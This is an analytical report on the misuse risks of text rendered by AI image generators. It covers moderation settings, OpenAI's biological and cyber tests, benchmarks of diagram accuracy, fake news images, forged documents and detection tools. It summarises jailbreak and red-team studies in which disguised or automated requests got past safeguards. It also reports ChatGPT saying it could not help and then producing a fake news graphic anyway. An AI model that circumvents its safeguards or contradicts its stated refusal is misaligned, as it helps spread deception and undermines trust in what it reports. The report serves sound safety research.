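How well the checks work may also depend on how people reach the model. Software that calls the image model through OpenAI's API, the interface for developers, can skip the chat model, which might otherwise decline or rewrite a request. API customers can also choose how strict the moderation is. According to *GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst*, a page from the reseller Oxen.ai, the "low" setting is less restrictive than "auto", though OpenAI still filters every prompt and picture. Oxen.ai appears to use "low" by default.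 OpenAI doesn't specify in either card whether it tested through ChatGPT or the API, or which setting it used, so the size of any effect is unknown.

Grading errors could make the numbers too low or too high. OpenAI's grader and its monitor both apply the company's own policies, so they may miss the same harmful pictures, which the test would then count as safe. In the April test of instant mode, the grader passed 2,427 pictures. If 1% of those were harmful and the checks also missed them, the number of harmful pictures shown would rise from 27 to about 51. In attack studies, the numbers may instead be too high, because software that tries thousands of variations may find pictures that the judge model overrates, although Xie and colleagues' manual review suggests that this was uncommon.

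OpenAI and the researchers also define harm differently. OpenAI checks whether a picture breaks its rules, and says it now relies less on matching pictures to a list of categories and more on judging whether the output could do real harm. Under that standard, OpenAI might allow a picture that only repeats a dangerous question, or a poster that leaves the dangerous details blank. Under Zhu and colleagues' scoring, such a poster could count as fully harmful.

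The definition of a failure matters most when failure rates are low. Xu and colleagues found that GPT Image 2 produced a picture for 6% of hateful statements, while OpenAI's September test found that 0.36% of hate prompts to Images 2.0 led to an unsafe picture. Xu and colleagues counted every picture returned, but OpenAI counted only those that its grader marked as violations. If the generator softened a slur on a sign, the picture would raise Xu and colleagues' rate but not OpenAI's.

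## Can a generated picture give real help to someone planning harm?

A generated picture can probably give real help to someone planning harm in some cases. In April 2026 a bioweapons expert examined pictures that OpenAI had made with Images 2.0 and judged some of them accurate enough that they might help a novice with a harmful task. OpenAI's next model stayed below the company's threshold for serious biological risk, and independent studies find many mistakes in generated diagrams and infographics. But newer models make fewer mistakes, and a picture that contains some mistakes can still be useful.

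### What a picture has to get right

Clear lettering in a generated picture is useful only if the words are also correct. The instructions on the kettle whiteboard need the right facts, since vinegar dissolves limescale and cooking oil doesn't. They also need the right quantities, because a spoonful of vinegar in a full kettle would do very little, and the right order, because the kettle must be rinsed after the vinegar is used to keep the tea from tasting sour.

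The labels in a diagram also have to point to the right parts. Suppose a diagram for descaling a coffee machine spells "water tank" and "drip tray" correctly but swaps their arrows. Someone who follows it will pour the vinegar into the drip tray. A test that only checks spelling would miss this error.

*Can AI Draw Science?* (Chen, 2026) lists similar faults in scientific figures, including invented parts and reversed relations, such as an arrow showing that one molecule activates another when it actually blocks it. The list is more useful than the paper's scores, which come from a pilot with only eight tasks and three systems.

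A picture that contains mistakes can more easily help with tasks that tolerate rough quantities. For example, a kettle will still come clean with 40% vinegar instead of 50%. How much the picture helps also depends on the reader's expertise. Experts can spot and correct a wrong step, but they need less help to begin with. Novices, who have the most to gain from a correct picture, are the least likely to notice a mistake.

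### OpenAI's April test

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm. It covers biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve themselves. In its system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI says a model meets the "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm.

To test Images 2.0, OpenAI wrote prompts for pictures, such as infographics, that could help a novice make dangerous substances like biotoxins (poisons from living things). It then asked a bioweapons expert to assess the pictures. The expert found that "in limited cases" they were accurate enough to potentially help a novice. OpenAI didn't say that the model had reached the High threshold, but it set the safeguards as if it had.

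This is the most direct evidence that harmful text in a generated picture can be useful. A specialist checked the content, and the company had no commercial reason to exaggerate the danger. However, it is weak evidence of how often this happens. The card leaves out both the number of prompts and the share of pictures the specialist judged accurate, so "limited cases" could mean 3 pictures out of 30 or 3 out of 3,000. It also leaves out whether the usual filters were on, so ordinary users might never have received these pictures.

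The card doesn't describe anyone trying to follow the instructions, even on a harmless substitute task. A page can be accurate and still leave out the practical skill that a novice lacks. How much the page helps also depends on what the novice could have found elsewhere, such as from a chatbot, and the card doesn't report that comparison.

### The biological safeguards and the 772-image test

After this finding, OpenAI wrote an image-specific version of its biological safety policy. The monitor described earlier applies this policy along with the company's other rules.

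OpenAI also uses the monitor's flags in its reviews of conversations, which combine human reviewers with reasoning models that have advanced knowledge of biology. These reviews could catch someone who spreads a dangerous request over several innocent-looking pictures, but only after that person has received some of them.

In the earlier 772-image test, the monitor's recall and precision were comparable to those of OpenAI's live safeguards for typed text. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful.

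Without figures for the monitor or the text safeguards, "comparable" is hard to interpret. The contents of the test set are also unclear. If all 772 images had violated the policy, every flag would have been correct, so precision would have been 100%. Presumably some of the images were harmless, such as ordinary biology diagrams.

A monitor's precision depends heavily on the proportion of harmless images. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful images and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones would have a precision of 98% on a test set that is half harmful. If only one image in 10,000 were harmful, as might be the case in everyday use, its precision would be below 0.5%.

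The test's size is less of a problem. If about half the images were harmful, 772 images would be enough to estimate recall to within three or four percentage points. It matters more whether the set included text deliberately made hard for software to read, and the card doesn't include that information.

### The September test

For Images 2.5, OpenAI switched to the method described earlier, in which the image model answers language-model test questions inside a picture. Graders marked only the final answers, using the same criteria as for typed answers.

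Neither Sunburst nor Flare reached the High threshold in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI kept the biological safeguards as a precaution. It also tested the monitor on another set of images, whose size it doesn't give, and again found the monitor comparable to the text safeguards.

In the April test, experts judged whether the pictures would be useful to a novice, while the September test measured how well the model could answer hard questions in a picture. The September method is easier to repeat and to compare with results for chatbots. But the graders ignored the steps in an infographic, which someone misusing it would probably rely on.

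OpenAI didn't publish the scores, so the models could have fallen just short of the threshold or far below it. They might have scored low because they lacked the information, drew it incorrectly, or refused to give it. OpenAI doesn't state in the card whether it tested a version without refusals.

The two results are compatible. In April the expert found that some pictures might help a novice, which is a lower standard than the High threshold. Images 2.5 could stay below that threshold and still occasionally produce a picture that might help a novice.

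### How much does a model lose by answering in a picture?

Hong and Zhou (2026) ran the closest public equivalent to the September test in *Evaluating Reasoning Fidelity in Visual Text Generation*. They asked GPT Image 2 to draw its working and final answer for 1,200 ordinary questions, and compared the results with typed answers from the language model GPT-5.2. They scored each step of the working as well as the final answer.

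| Questions | Correct answers, typed | Correct answers, drawn | Valid steps, typed | Valid steps, drawn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School science (400) | 98.8% | 96.5% | 99.4% | 93.1% |
| Reading comprehension (300) | 87.0% | 82.6% | 93.6% | 90.1% |
| Competition maths (500) | 93.4% | 72.8% | 96.9% | 84.5% |

In school science, the drawn answers were almost as good as the typed ones, but the steps were noticeably worse, with an error rate of 6.9% per step when drawn and 0.6% when typed. If errors were independent, a ten-step explanation would have no errors about 49% of the time when drawn and 94% of the time when typed.

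The two columns come from different models, so drawing may not explain the whole gap. GPT-5.2 also graded the steps, and it may have scored its own too high.

Google's original Nano Banana got 98.1% of the science answers right, but only 31.9% of its steps were valid. In maths, 99.6% of its characters were clearly readable, but only 41.9% of its steps were valid. Apparently the model often reached the right answer in some other way and then drew working that didn't support it. A test that grades only final answers, like OpenAI's in September, could therefore overestimate how much a reader would learn from the instructions in a picture.

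### Why OpenAI tested cybersecurity only in September

In April, OpenAI argued that image models can't create and run code in a way that would let someone scale up cyberattacks. It concluded that it had no evidence that Images 2.0 poses a meaningful cybersecurity risk, and the card reports no test of this.

That argument covers attacks that the model carries out itself, but not advice. A picture can explain a weakness in a system or show commands for a person to type into a computer. By September, OpenAI was applying the argument only to AI self-improvement and had begun to measure cybersecurity.

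OpenAI doesn't explain the change. The new method may have made the test easy to run, since the company already had the questions and marking criteria. OpenAI had also become more concerned about cybersecurity in general. In July, its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated that family of language models High in both cybersecurity and biology. On September 1, a week before the Images 2.5 card, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

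The large contrast with the image models doesn't show that giving an answer as a picture removes most of the danger, because the image models may know less about computer security than GPT-5.6 or Astra to begin with.

### Newer models and other companies

OpenAI's announcement of Images 2.6 has sections on speed, animation, developer controls and pricing, but none on safety. Any newer biological or cybersecurity results would be in that model's system card, and the September findings may already be out of date.

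Google DeepMind inferred from tests of another model that its image model Nano Banana 2 was unlikely to reach any of the company's "Critical Capability Levels", which play a similar role to OpenAI's thresholds. It had tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, its most capable general model at the time, and found that it did not reach any of these levels. It expected Nano Banana 2 to perform similarly.

This is a reasonable way to roughly estimate the limits of an image model's knowledge. It is less informative about whether a diagram could explain a procedure better than typed text, because that also depends on the picture.

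### How often are infographics wrong?

In *IGenBench*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten generators on 600 infographics of 30 types. They based the prompts on real infographics, and each prompt included all the data. Gemini 2.5 Pro then answered 5,259 yes-or-no questions about the results, such as whether the title was right and whether every item appeared. The table shows five of the models.

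| Model | Checks passed | Infographics with every check passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nano Banana Pro | 90% | 49% |
| Seedream 4.5 | 61% | 6% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 55% | 12% |
| Nano Banana | 48% | 2% |
| Qwen-Image | 36% | 1% |

The second column is much lower because an infographic fails if it misses any one of its checks, and each had about nine. If Nano Banana Pro had a 90% chance of passing each check independently, it would get about 40% of infographics completely right. It actually got 49%, so its mistakes were somewhat concentrated in the harder pictures.

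Nano Banana Pro passed 98% of the checks on titles but only 84% of the checks for complete data. In one example, it drew 16 circles for a list of 15 websites. A missing or extra item could be a serious problem in a set of instructions.

These results could understate or overstate how well image generators can produce usable harmful instructions. The scoring counts a wrong decorative icon as much as a missing number, although the icon would make no difference to someone following a procedure. But the prompts supplied all the facts, whereas a generator that composes its own text can also get the facts wrong.

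*KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests that kind of knowledge with 1,622 requests about specific facts and 550 broader ones. For example, a picture of parallel light passing through a convex lens is correct only if the rays come together on the other side. In these tests, existing generators showed notable gaps in their knowledge.

They also checked how well their judge model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found errors in 480 pictures. It missed about 20% of the errors that people had marked, and about 8% of the errors it reported were not errors according to those people. It reported about 13% fewer errors than people did, so accuracy figures from automatic judges may be slightly too high, at least for factual pictures.

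### How often are scientific diagrams wrong?

Diagrams add another difficulty because much of their meaning is in how their parts connect. *SciFlow-Bench* (2026), a benchmark built from 500 real scientific diagrams, notes that a professional-looking diagram can contain reversed dependencies, missing steps or connections with no basis in the source. *PaperBanana* (2026) reports that wrong connections were the main fault of its system for illustrating research papers. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for scientists, also notes that generated figures can look more correct than they are.

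In *SciDiagBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared generated diagrams with the originals from scientific papers. A language model wrote a prompt from each paper, and Nano Banana Pro drew the diagram. Three PhD students compared 110 pairs, with no fixed requirement to choose the more accurate diagram. In the 105 pairs where their verdicts didn't conflict, they preferred the original 70 times and the generated version 35 times.

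The generated diagrams won a third of the comparisons against published ones, which is impressive, but this doesn't show how many were correct, because the students could also have preferred a diagram for its design. Across the four systems they tested, Wang and colleagues found that the diagrams organised abstract ideas well but were weak on complicated structures and precise physical details.

The benchmark also leaves out chemical reactions and mechanical drawings, because specialised software is better suited to them. It therefore provides little evidence about some of the technical diagrams where small errors would matter most.

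*PaperBanana* compared graphs drawn by an image model with graphs produced by code. The image model's graphs looked better but contained more invented numbers and repeated elements. Someone who wants an accurate graph may therefore do better with a coding model, and a text filter can scan the code it writes.

### Do reasoning and web search reduce the errors?

Reasoning and web search seem to reduce factual errors, but how much depends on the model. In Google DeepMind's ratings for factual infographics, reasoning and search raised Nano Banana 2's score by the 40 points described earlier. The better underlying model made much more difference. Even without reasoning and search, Nano Banana 2 scored 193 points higher than the original Nano Banana, which on the usual scale means winning about 75% of comparisons.

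Web search may help more when the image generator has less knowledge of its own. *Gen-Searcher* (2026) describes an agent trained to search the web in several stages before a generator makes an image. The agent raised the score of Qwen-Image, an open model, from 0.62 to 0.77 on WISE, a test of making images that require knowledge.

Search can also introduce errors. *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) reports that failed visual searches can lead to distorted spaces, blended identities and unwanted styles in the picture. These faults would matter more in a portrait than in a page of instructions, where a wrong quantity from an unreliable web page would probably be a bigger problem.

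A successful search supplies facts, but a generator can still make mistakes when it puts them in a picture. The generators in Tang and colleagues' test had all the facts they needed, yet the best one made a mistake in about half its infographics. A system that checks its finished picture against its sources could catch some of these mistakes, as a person would.

Dangerous information that a web search can find is already public. A generated picture containing it could still help a novice by presenting only the relevant parts, in order, but that helps less than revealing something the novice could not have found.

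### Do the mistakes make these pictures safe?

Mistakes make a harmful picture less useful on average, but they are a poor safeguard because a user can ask for several versions. If each had an independent 49% chance of being completely right, at least one of three would be right about 87% of the time. A novice might not know which version to trust, though comparing them would reveal some mistakes, except those the model makes every time.

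Wrong instructions can also injure whoever follows them, or the people next door.

The mistakes are becoming less common. In Hong and Zhou's maths test, GPT Image 1.5 at medium quality got 52.0% of the answers and 61.5% of the steps right. GPT Image 2, which OpenAI released about four months later, got 72.8% of the answers and 84.5% of the steps right.

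## Is this riskier than getting the same text from a chatbot?

For dangerous instructions, a picture is usually no riskier than a typed answer and is often less useful. The main exception is when a provider guards its image generator less well than its chatbot and the user has no other easy way to get the text. For forged documents, fake news reports and misleading infographics, the picture is probably riskier, because people judge them partly by how they look.

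### What a picture of instructions adds

Someone who gets the four lines on the kettle whiteboard as a picture can type them out in a minute, and most phones can copy text from a photo automatically, so the result is the same as if a chatbot had typed them. A diagram may be more useful than its text alone if it shows something hard to describe, such as how two parts fit together, but models still make many mistakes in diagrams.

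So an image generator adds to the risk only if it helps people who couldn't have got the same text elsewhere. Suppose a is the chance that a person could get it from a chatbot, a website or a book, and b is the chance that an image generator would supply it if all of those failed. Access to the generator then raises the person's chance of success by

(1 − a) × b

As a hypothetical example, if b is 50%, the generator adds 5 percentage points when a is 90% and 45 points when a is 10%. Weak image safeguards therefore matter most for information that is hard to find, and they will matter more as chatbots become harder to jailbreak.

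The main reason to worry more about images is that harmful text may be more likely to get past safeguards in an image than in a chatbot's reply. Models probably refuse fewer requests for images than for typed text, though it isn't clear how many fewer, and many image filters miss written words.

People also worry that text in a picture can get past filters that read only typed messages, for instance on a forum. This weakness is real but has little to do with image generators, because anyone who already has the text can post a screenshot of it, which the same filters would also miss.

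If the user supplied the instructions, the value of a is 100% and the generator adds nothing to what that user knows. The argument about b applies only to text the generator composes. A user could still use the generator to turn existing instructions into a clear poster for other people, but a word processor can do that too.

### How hard is it to get the text from a chatbot?

StrongREJECT, a 2024 paper that supplied one of the lists of harmful requests in Xie and colleagues' study, found that many chatbot jailbreaks with high reported success rates got poor answers. Other researchers had often counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, even if it was vague or wrong. StrongREJECT's scoring gives a refusal zero and otherwise grades how specific and convincing the answer is. The paper also found that jailbreaks tended to make a model less capable, so even a model that stopped refusing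 might give worse answers than usual.

The same caution applies to pictures, some of which only repeat the dangerous question.

OpenAI later adopted StrongREJECT as one of its tests. OpenAI's *Evaluations hub* describes a metric called goodness@0.1, which measures how safe the model's answers are against the most effective 10% of jailbreak techniques for each request. This is stricter than averaging over all techniques, and more realistic, because an attacker can discard the ones that don't work.

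Newer jailbreaks may do less damage to the answers. Penligent, a security company, cites the UK AI Security Institute's attacks on GPT-5.6 to argue that a successful jailbreak may preserve much of a model's ability. This is weak evidence because Penligent is a vendor interpreting someone else's tests. Penligent also warns that the attacks don't show that the public version of GPT-5.6 has an 83% jailbreak rate, or that an ordinary user could repeat them.

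The leading chatbots have meanwhile become harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes two tests. The first uses a fixed set of hostile prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity. AI attackers wrote the prompts, and half came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Astra refused at high rates. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to them because the attackers wrote the prompts to get past older GPT models.

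In the second test, the attacker converses with the model and adapts its strategy to the answers. Graders score each answer on whether it could meaningfully help with the harmful request, which avoids the mistake StrongREJECT identified. The attacker gets a set number of attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them, so a small chance of failure per attempt adds up. Astra did better than earlier models on this test too, against attackers quite different from the ones in its training.

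OpenAI ran both tests on the model alone, without the classifiers that protect the public version, so real users should find jailbreaks harder than these attackers did. The company's image tests measured the whole system with its checks in place, so the two sets of results can't show which of OpenAI's products is easier to misuse.

The attack studies also can't show whether image generators are riskier than chatbots. Xie and colleagues succeeded with more than 90% of their attacks on GPT Image 2, but that model came out in April, and they didn't use the same software to seek typed answers from Astra. No published study seems to have given one attacker the same goals and number of attempts on both a current chatbot and a current image generator.

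Someone who can't get harmful text from ChatGPT can try other companies' chatbots, or download an open language model and run it without the provider's checks. This limits how much an image generator with weak safeguards can add, since a chatbot with weak safeguards may already provide a lot of the same text. The exception is information that only the most advanced models can provide, so an image generator built on one of those models could matter if its own safeguards were poor.

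### Length, accuracy and monitoring

A chatbot is better for anything long or exact. It can write several thousand words, which the user can search or paste into another program. An image has room for perhaps a page, and Hong and Zhou found that the steps in it are more likely to be wrong. The expert who reviewed OpenAI's infographics found a few that might help a novice, but a typed answer with the same content would presumably have helped at least as much.

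Providers can also monitor typed answers more closely than text inside images. To guard against the misuse of its language models for hacking, OpenAI trains them to refuse, runs separate classifiers and later reviews use for abuse. With GPT-5.6 it added activation classifiers, which check the model's internal values for signs of misuse while it is working. OpenAI describes nothing similar for its image models. If an image model composes the wording itself, it may be possible to check that wording only once, when the picture is finished.

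That single check could still work well. For biological risks, OpenAI found the image monitor about as accurate as its filters for typed text, and it applies the same account reviews to both. The difference in monitoring may therefore be small for biology at OpenAI, but it could be much larger for other subjects or at companies that rely on scene filters.

Once the user has saved the answer, the provider has no further control over it in either form.

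### Fake news reports and false infographics

Anyone can type a false claim such as "The chancellor has resigned". Making it look like a report from a national broadcaster is much harder, but an image generator can do it in seconds.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested Nano Banana Pro soon after its release. Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025), in *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, asked the model for a picture to support each of 30 false claims that had recently spread online, on subjects such as health, politics and well-known brands. It produced all 30 at the first attempt. If its underlying refusal rate for such requests were 10%, the chance of that result would be only about 4%.

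Many of these pictures relied on writing. One was a graph with the claim that measles gives long-term protection against cancer. Others showed a CNN report that a study had proved vaccines cause autism, and a Ukrainian news site's report that President Zelensky has a Russian passport.

In three cases, the model added convincing details that the researchers hadn't asked for. For example, a request about a false post by the head of Cracker Barrel, an American restaurant chain, didn't name the person, but the model included the person's name in an invented social media handle. So even when the user supplies the lie, the text the model writes can make it more believable.

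The German newsroom CORRECTIV ran a smaller test, asking ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI for news posts in the style of real outlets, using eight false claims (Notebookcheck, *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*, August 2026). ChatGPT produced the most convincing fakes, most of them immediately. Gemini also complied but made more spelling and lettering mistakes. Copilot imitated Tagesschau, Germany's main television news programme, but always added a small "AI-Generated" label. Meta AI produced a post in only one case, and that post left out the false claim.

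ChatGPT imitated Tagesschau and the newspaper Bild but not the New York Times or the BBC. OpenAI didn't explain why, but it may protect particular outlets by name and have covered fewer German ones. In another run, ChatGPT wrote that it couldn't help make such a graphic, then produced it anyway. *Mind the GAP* found the same weakness with other tools.

More recent tests suggest that the problem continues. NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) found that a new OpenAI generator made false images about candidates in the 2026 US midterm elections 80% of the time. Some of those images may have been harmful because of what they depicted rather than any text in them. A second test, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026), clearly involved written text. ChatGPT readily drew fake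 front pages of real newspapers carrying false stories about European leaders.

The 80% is very different from OpenAI's own results for Images 2.5, in which fewer than 1% of political prompts produced a prohibited picture that reached the user. The two tests used different prompts, and OpenAI counted only pictures that its grader marked as breaking its rules. A grader may also have no way to tell from the picture whether a headline such as "Senator resigns" is true.

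It's hard to say whether generators are becoming more likely to comply with harmful requests over time. In 2024, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* reported that four popular tools created election disinformation in 41% of cases, but it used different prompts, so the rise from 41% to 80% or 100% doesn't establish a trend. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, gathered better evidence by repeating one test on six image generators in spring and autumn 2026. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that only one company had made real safety improvements.

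### Do chatbots do better with false claims?

Chatbots seem to handle false claims better than image generators do. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia. NPR and NewsGuard wrote the 30 test questions based on false stories that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots were also less likely than search engines to pass on falsehoods uncritically.

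The Brennan Center got a similar result for conspiracy theories about American elections. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers. The researchers posed as people sympathetic to the theories and kept pressing, but every chatbot disputed every theory. Half of the answers still contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation. In the same project, every image tool they used made at least some deceptive pictures.

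Chatbots did worse in other tests. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January on 10 false claims in the news, and they repeated the claims more than 28% of the time, which is still far below 30 out of 30.

These tests, however, give the two systems different tasks. Researchers ask the chatbot about a false claim, which it can correct, but they ask the image generator for a picture of a fake broadcast, which it can only draw, change or refuse. For a fair comparison, they would have to ask the chatbot to write the fake broadcast.

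Part of the Brennan Center's work comes closer to this. All the chatbots gave advice on how to make deceptive election content convincing. When the researchers asked for 100 ready-made image prompts, most refused, but Grok wrote them. So at least some chatbots will help with deception when asked directly, and the gap between deception in typed text and in images is probably smaller than the gap between 28% and 100%.

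Even if every chatbot refused to write the text, that would barely hinder a forger who can write a one-line lie. For fake news, the added risk from an image generator depends on whether the forger could get an equally convincing picture some other way. A skilled designer could, but most people couldn't, at least not in a few seconds.

### Forged notices, receipts and other documents

People could already forge a receipt or a bank letter with image-editing software, but this took skill and time. An image generator can now draw the whole document from a description, or change one number in a photo of a real one.

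The Brennan Center asked ChatGPT to create a federal agency document suggesting a cover-up of election fraud. Norden recalled to Hendrix that the thinking mode refused, but the researchers later got a version from instant mode that named the Department of Homeland Security. This is only one example, but it fits OpenAI's finding that thinking mode produces fewer violations. Norden also said that the tools often added government seals and the names or faces of real officials without being asked, and that the text, which might have exposed a fake a couple of years ago, was now very convincing.

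People also use AI to forge identity documents. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of research on forged identity documents, cites a news story about a technology worker in Bengaluru who made realistic-looking Indian identity cards with Nano Banana. It also cites a report that attributes a campaign using AI-forged military IDs to Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group. There seem to be no good public figures on how often people lose money because of such forgeries.

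Software that detects AI-generated images works less well on documents than on ordinary photos. In *Beyond Natural Images*, Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 545 photos of real documents, such as books, receipts and tickets, and 545 photos of other things. They used the same image generators to make altered versions of both sets. They then set each detector's threshold so that it passed 95% of the real photos, and measured how many of the generated images it caught.

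| Detector | Ordinary pictures caught | Documents caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DDA | 72.7% | 59.4% |
| B-Free | 65.3% | 51.5% |
| MIRROR | 56.2% | 49.4% |
| OmniAID | 38.0% | 29.5% |
| DRCT | 14.4% | 19.0% |
| Effort | 2.9% | 5.3% |

The four best detectors did worse on documents. DRCT and Effort did slightly better on them, but both caught so few pictures of either kind that the difference means little. At this threshold, a detector guessing at random would catch 5%.

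Much of a document is blank paper, which may give a detector little to analyze. The detector B-Free identified 42.7% of the fakes from areas without text and 53.2% from areas with a moderate amount of text. Training detectors on documents narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

Even the best detector, DDA, would be hard to use in an accounts department. If 100 of 10,000 receipts were fake, DDA would catch about 59 of them and wrongly flag about 495 real receipts, so only about one flagged receipt in nine would be fake. A stricter threshold would flag fewer real receipts but miss more fakes. These results come from existing photos altered by open generators, so they may not apply to documents that ChatGPT or Gemini draws from scratch.

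For forged documents, an image is clearly more dangerous than the same text from a chatbot, because a chatbot can write a convincing letter from a bank, but someone still has to make the text look like a real bank letter.

### Hateful posters

Xu and colleagues found that generators differ greatly in whether they will copy hateful text. But a bigot can type a slur without a generator, and the typed slur can hurt people just as much. The generator adds a professional design, and sometimes a scene that makes the message worse.

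Testing with blunt requests can overstate how well a system blocks political and hateful pictures. Help Net Security's *How AI image tools can be tricked into making political propaganda* describes a study that used OpenAI's first native image generator through three versions of ChatGPT. The researchers wrote 240 requests for images of real leaders in politically damaging scenes, such as with extremist symbols. The system blocked all the plain requests, but up to 86% got through when the researchers disguised them.

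Adding a strict instruction to the system stopped all the disguised requests, but in some cases it also blocked every harmless political request in the test. The study is mainly about what the pictures showed, so it gives little evidence of how the system would treat the same slogans as text on a poster.

### Do social platforms read the words?

Some social platforms read text in pictures. In 2018 Facebook announced Rosetta, a system that extracted text from more than a billion images and video frames a day on Facebook and Instagram. The company could pass that text to the classifiers that look for hate speech in typed posts. It is less clear how thoroughly each platform checks such text today, or what it does with the results.

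Reading the words in an image probably helps most with slurs and threats, because a classifier can recognise them from the wording alone. It helps much less with fake news. In late July 2026, a false Tagesschau report about the attack on Berlin's Christopher Street Day parade circulated on TikTok, X, Instagram and Facebook, according to Notebookcheck. Someone had apparently made it with ChatGPT. The platforms may have read the text correctly, but OCR software would have extracted an ordinary news headline, and a filter would have needed to check whether Tagesschau had published it.

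A typed post with the same false claim would raise the same problem, but fewer people might believe it without the broadcaster's logo. This is an inference, since none of these tests measured whether readers trusted a picture more than the same words in a plain post. It would be fairly easy to test by showing people both versions.

Readers who ask a chatbot whether a picture is real may get a wrong answer. Norden told Hendrix that the chatbots were all poor at recognising AI-generated images, including ones from their own companies' tools. They sometimes connected a fake picture to a real event or credited it to a real photographer.

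### What provenance marks show

OpenAI now uses two marks, C2PA metadata and the SynthID watermark, that help show which tool made a picture. If detection software finds a valid mark, that is good evidence that an AI tool made or changed the picture.

A mark showing that an AI tool made or edited an image isn't evidence that the words in it are false. A charity's poster about kettle safety and a poster of dangerous lies could carry the same mark. A mark is more informative on a document. A bank has little reason to send a letter made by an image generator, so a mark on an image of a bank letter should make people suspicious, although someone might have used an AI tool to sharpen a photo of a real letter.

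A missing mark shows very little about where a picture came from. The picture might be a real photo, it might come from an open model whose user skipped the watermark, or a screenshot might have removed its metadata.

Readers don't need any software to see a visible label, but these labels are easy to remove. Chomnalez and Rubinson found that people could crop out the visible mark on Nano Banana Pro's pictures. In CORRECTIV's test, Copilot was the only one of the four assistants that added a visible label.

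Invisible marks are useful only to people who have a tool that can read them. A California law that took effect on August 2, 2026 requires AI companies to put a mark in the metadata of generated images. Norden pointed out that the law doesn't require the mark to be readable by other companies' tools. OpenAI's use of Google DeepMind's watermark could make checking easier if each company's detection tool recognises the other company's images.

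### Which route is worse?

The answer depends on the kind of harm, and for several kinds the evidence is thin.

| Kind of harm | Riskier route | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous instructions that the system composes | Usually the chatbot, but the picture if its safeguards are much weaker | Typed steps contain fewer errors. No study has compared jailbreaks of current systems fairly. |
| Dangerous instructions that the user supplies | Neither | The user already has the information. |
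| Fake news reports | Picture | Nano Banana Pro drew all 30 false claims, and three of the four assistants in CORRECTIV's test made fake news posts. Nobody measured whether readers believed them. |
| False infographics | Probably the picture | A few examples from NewsGuard's test, with no comparison of how readers react. |
| Forged receipts, notices and identity documents | Picture | The best detector missed about 41% of generated documents. Good figures on actual fraud are lacking. |
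| Hateful posters | Picture, by a small margin | Some generators copy nearly all hateful statements, but anyone can write the words without help. |
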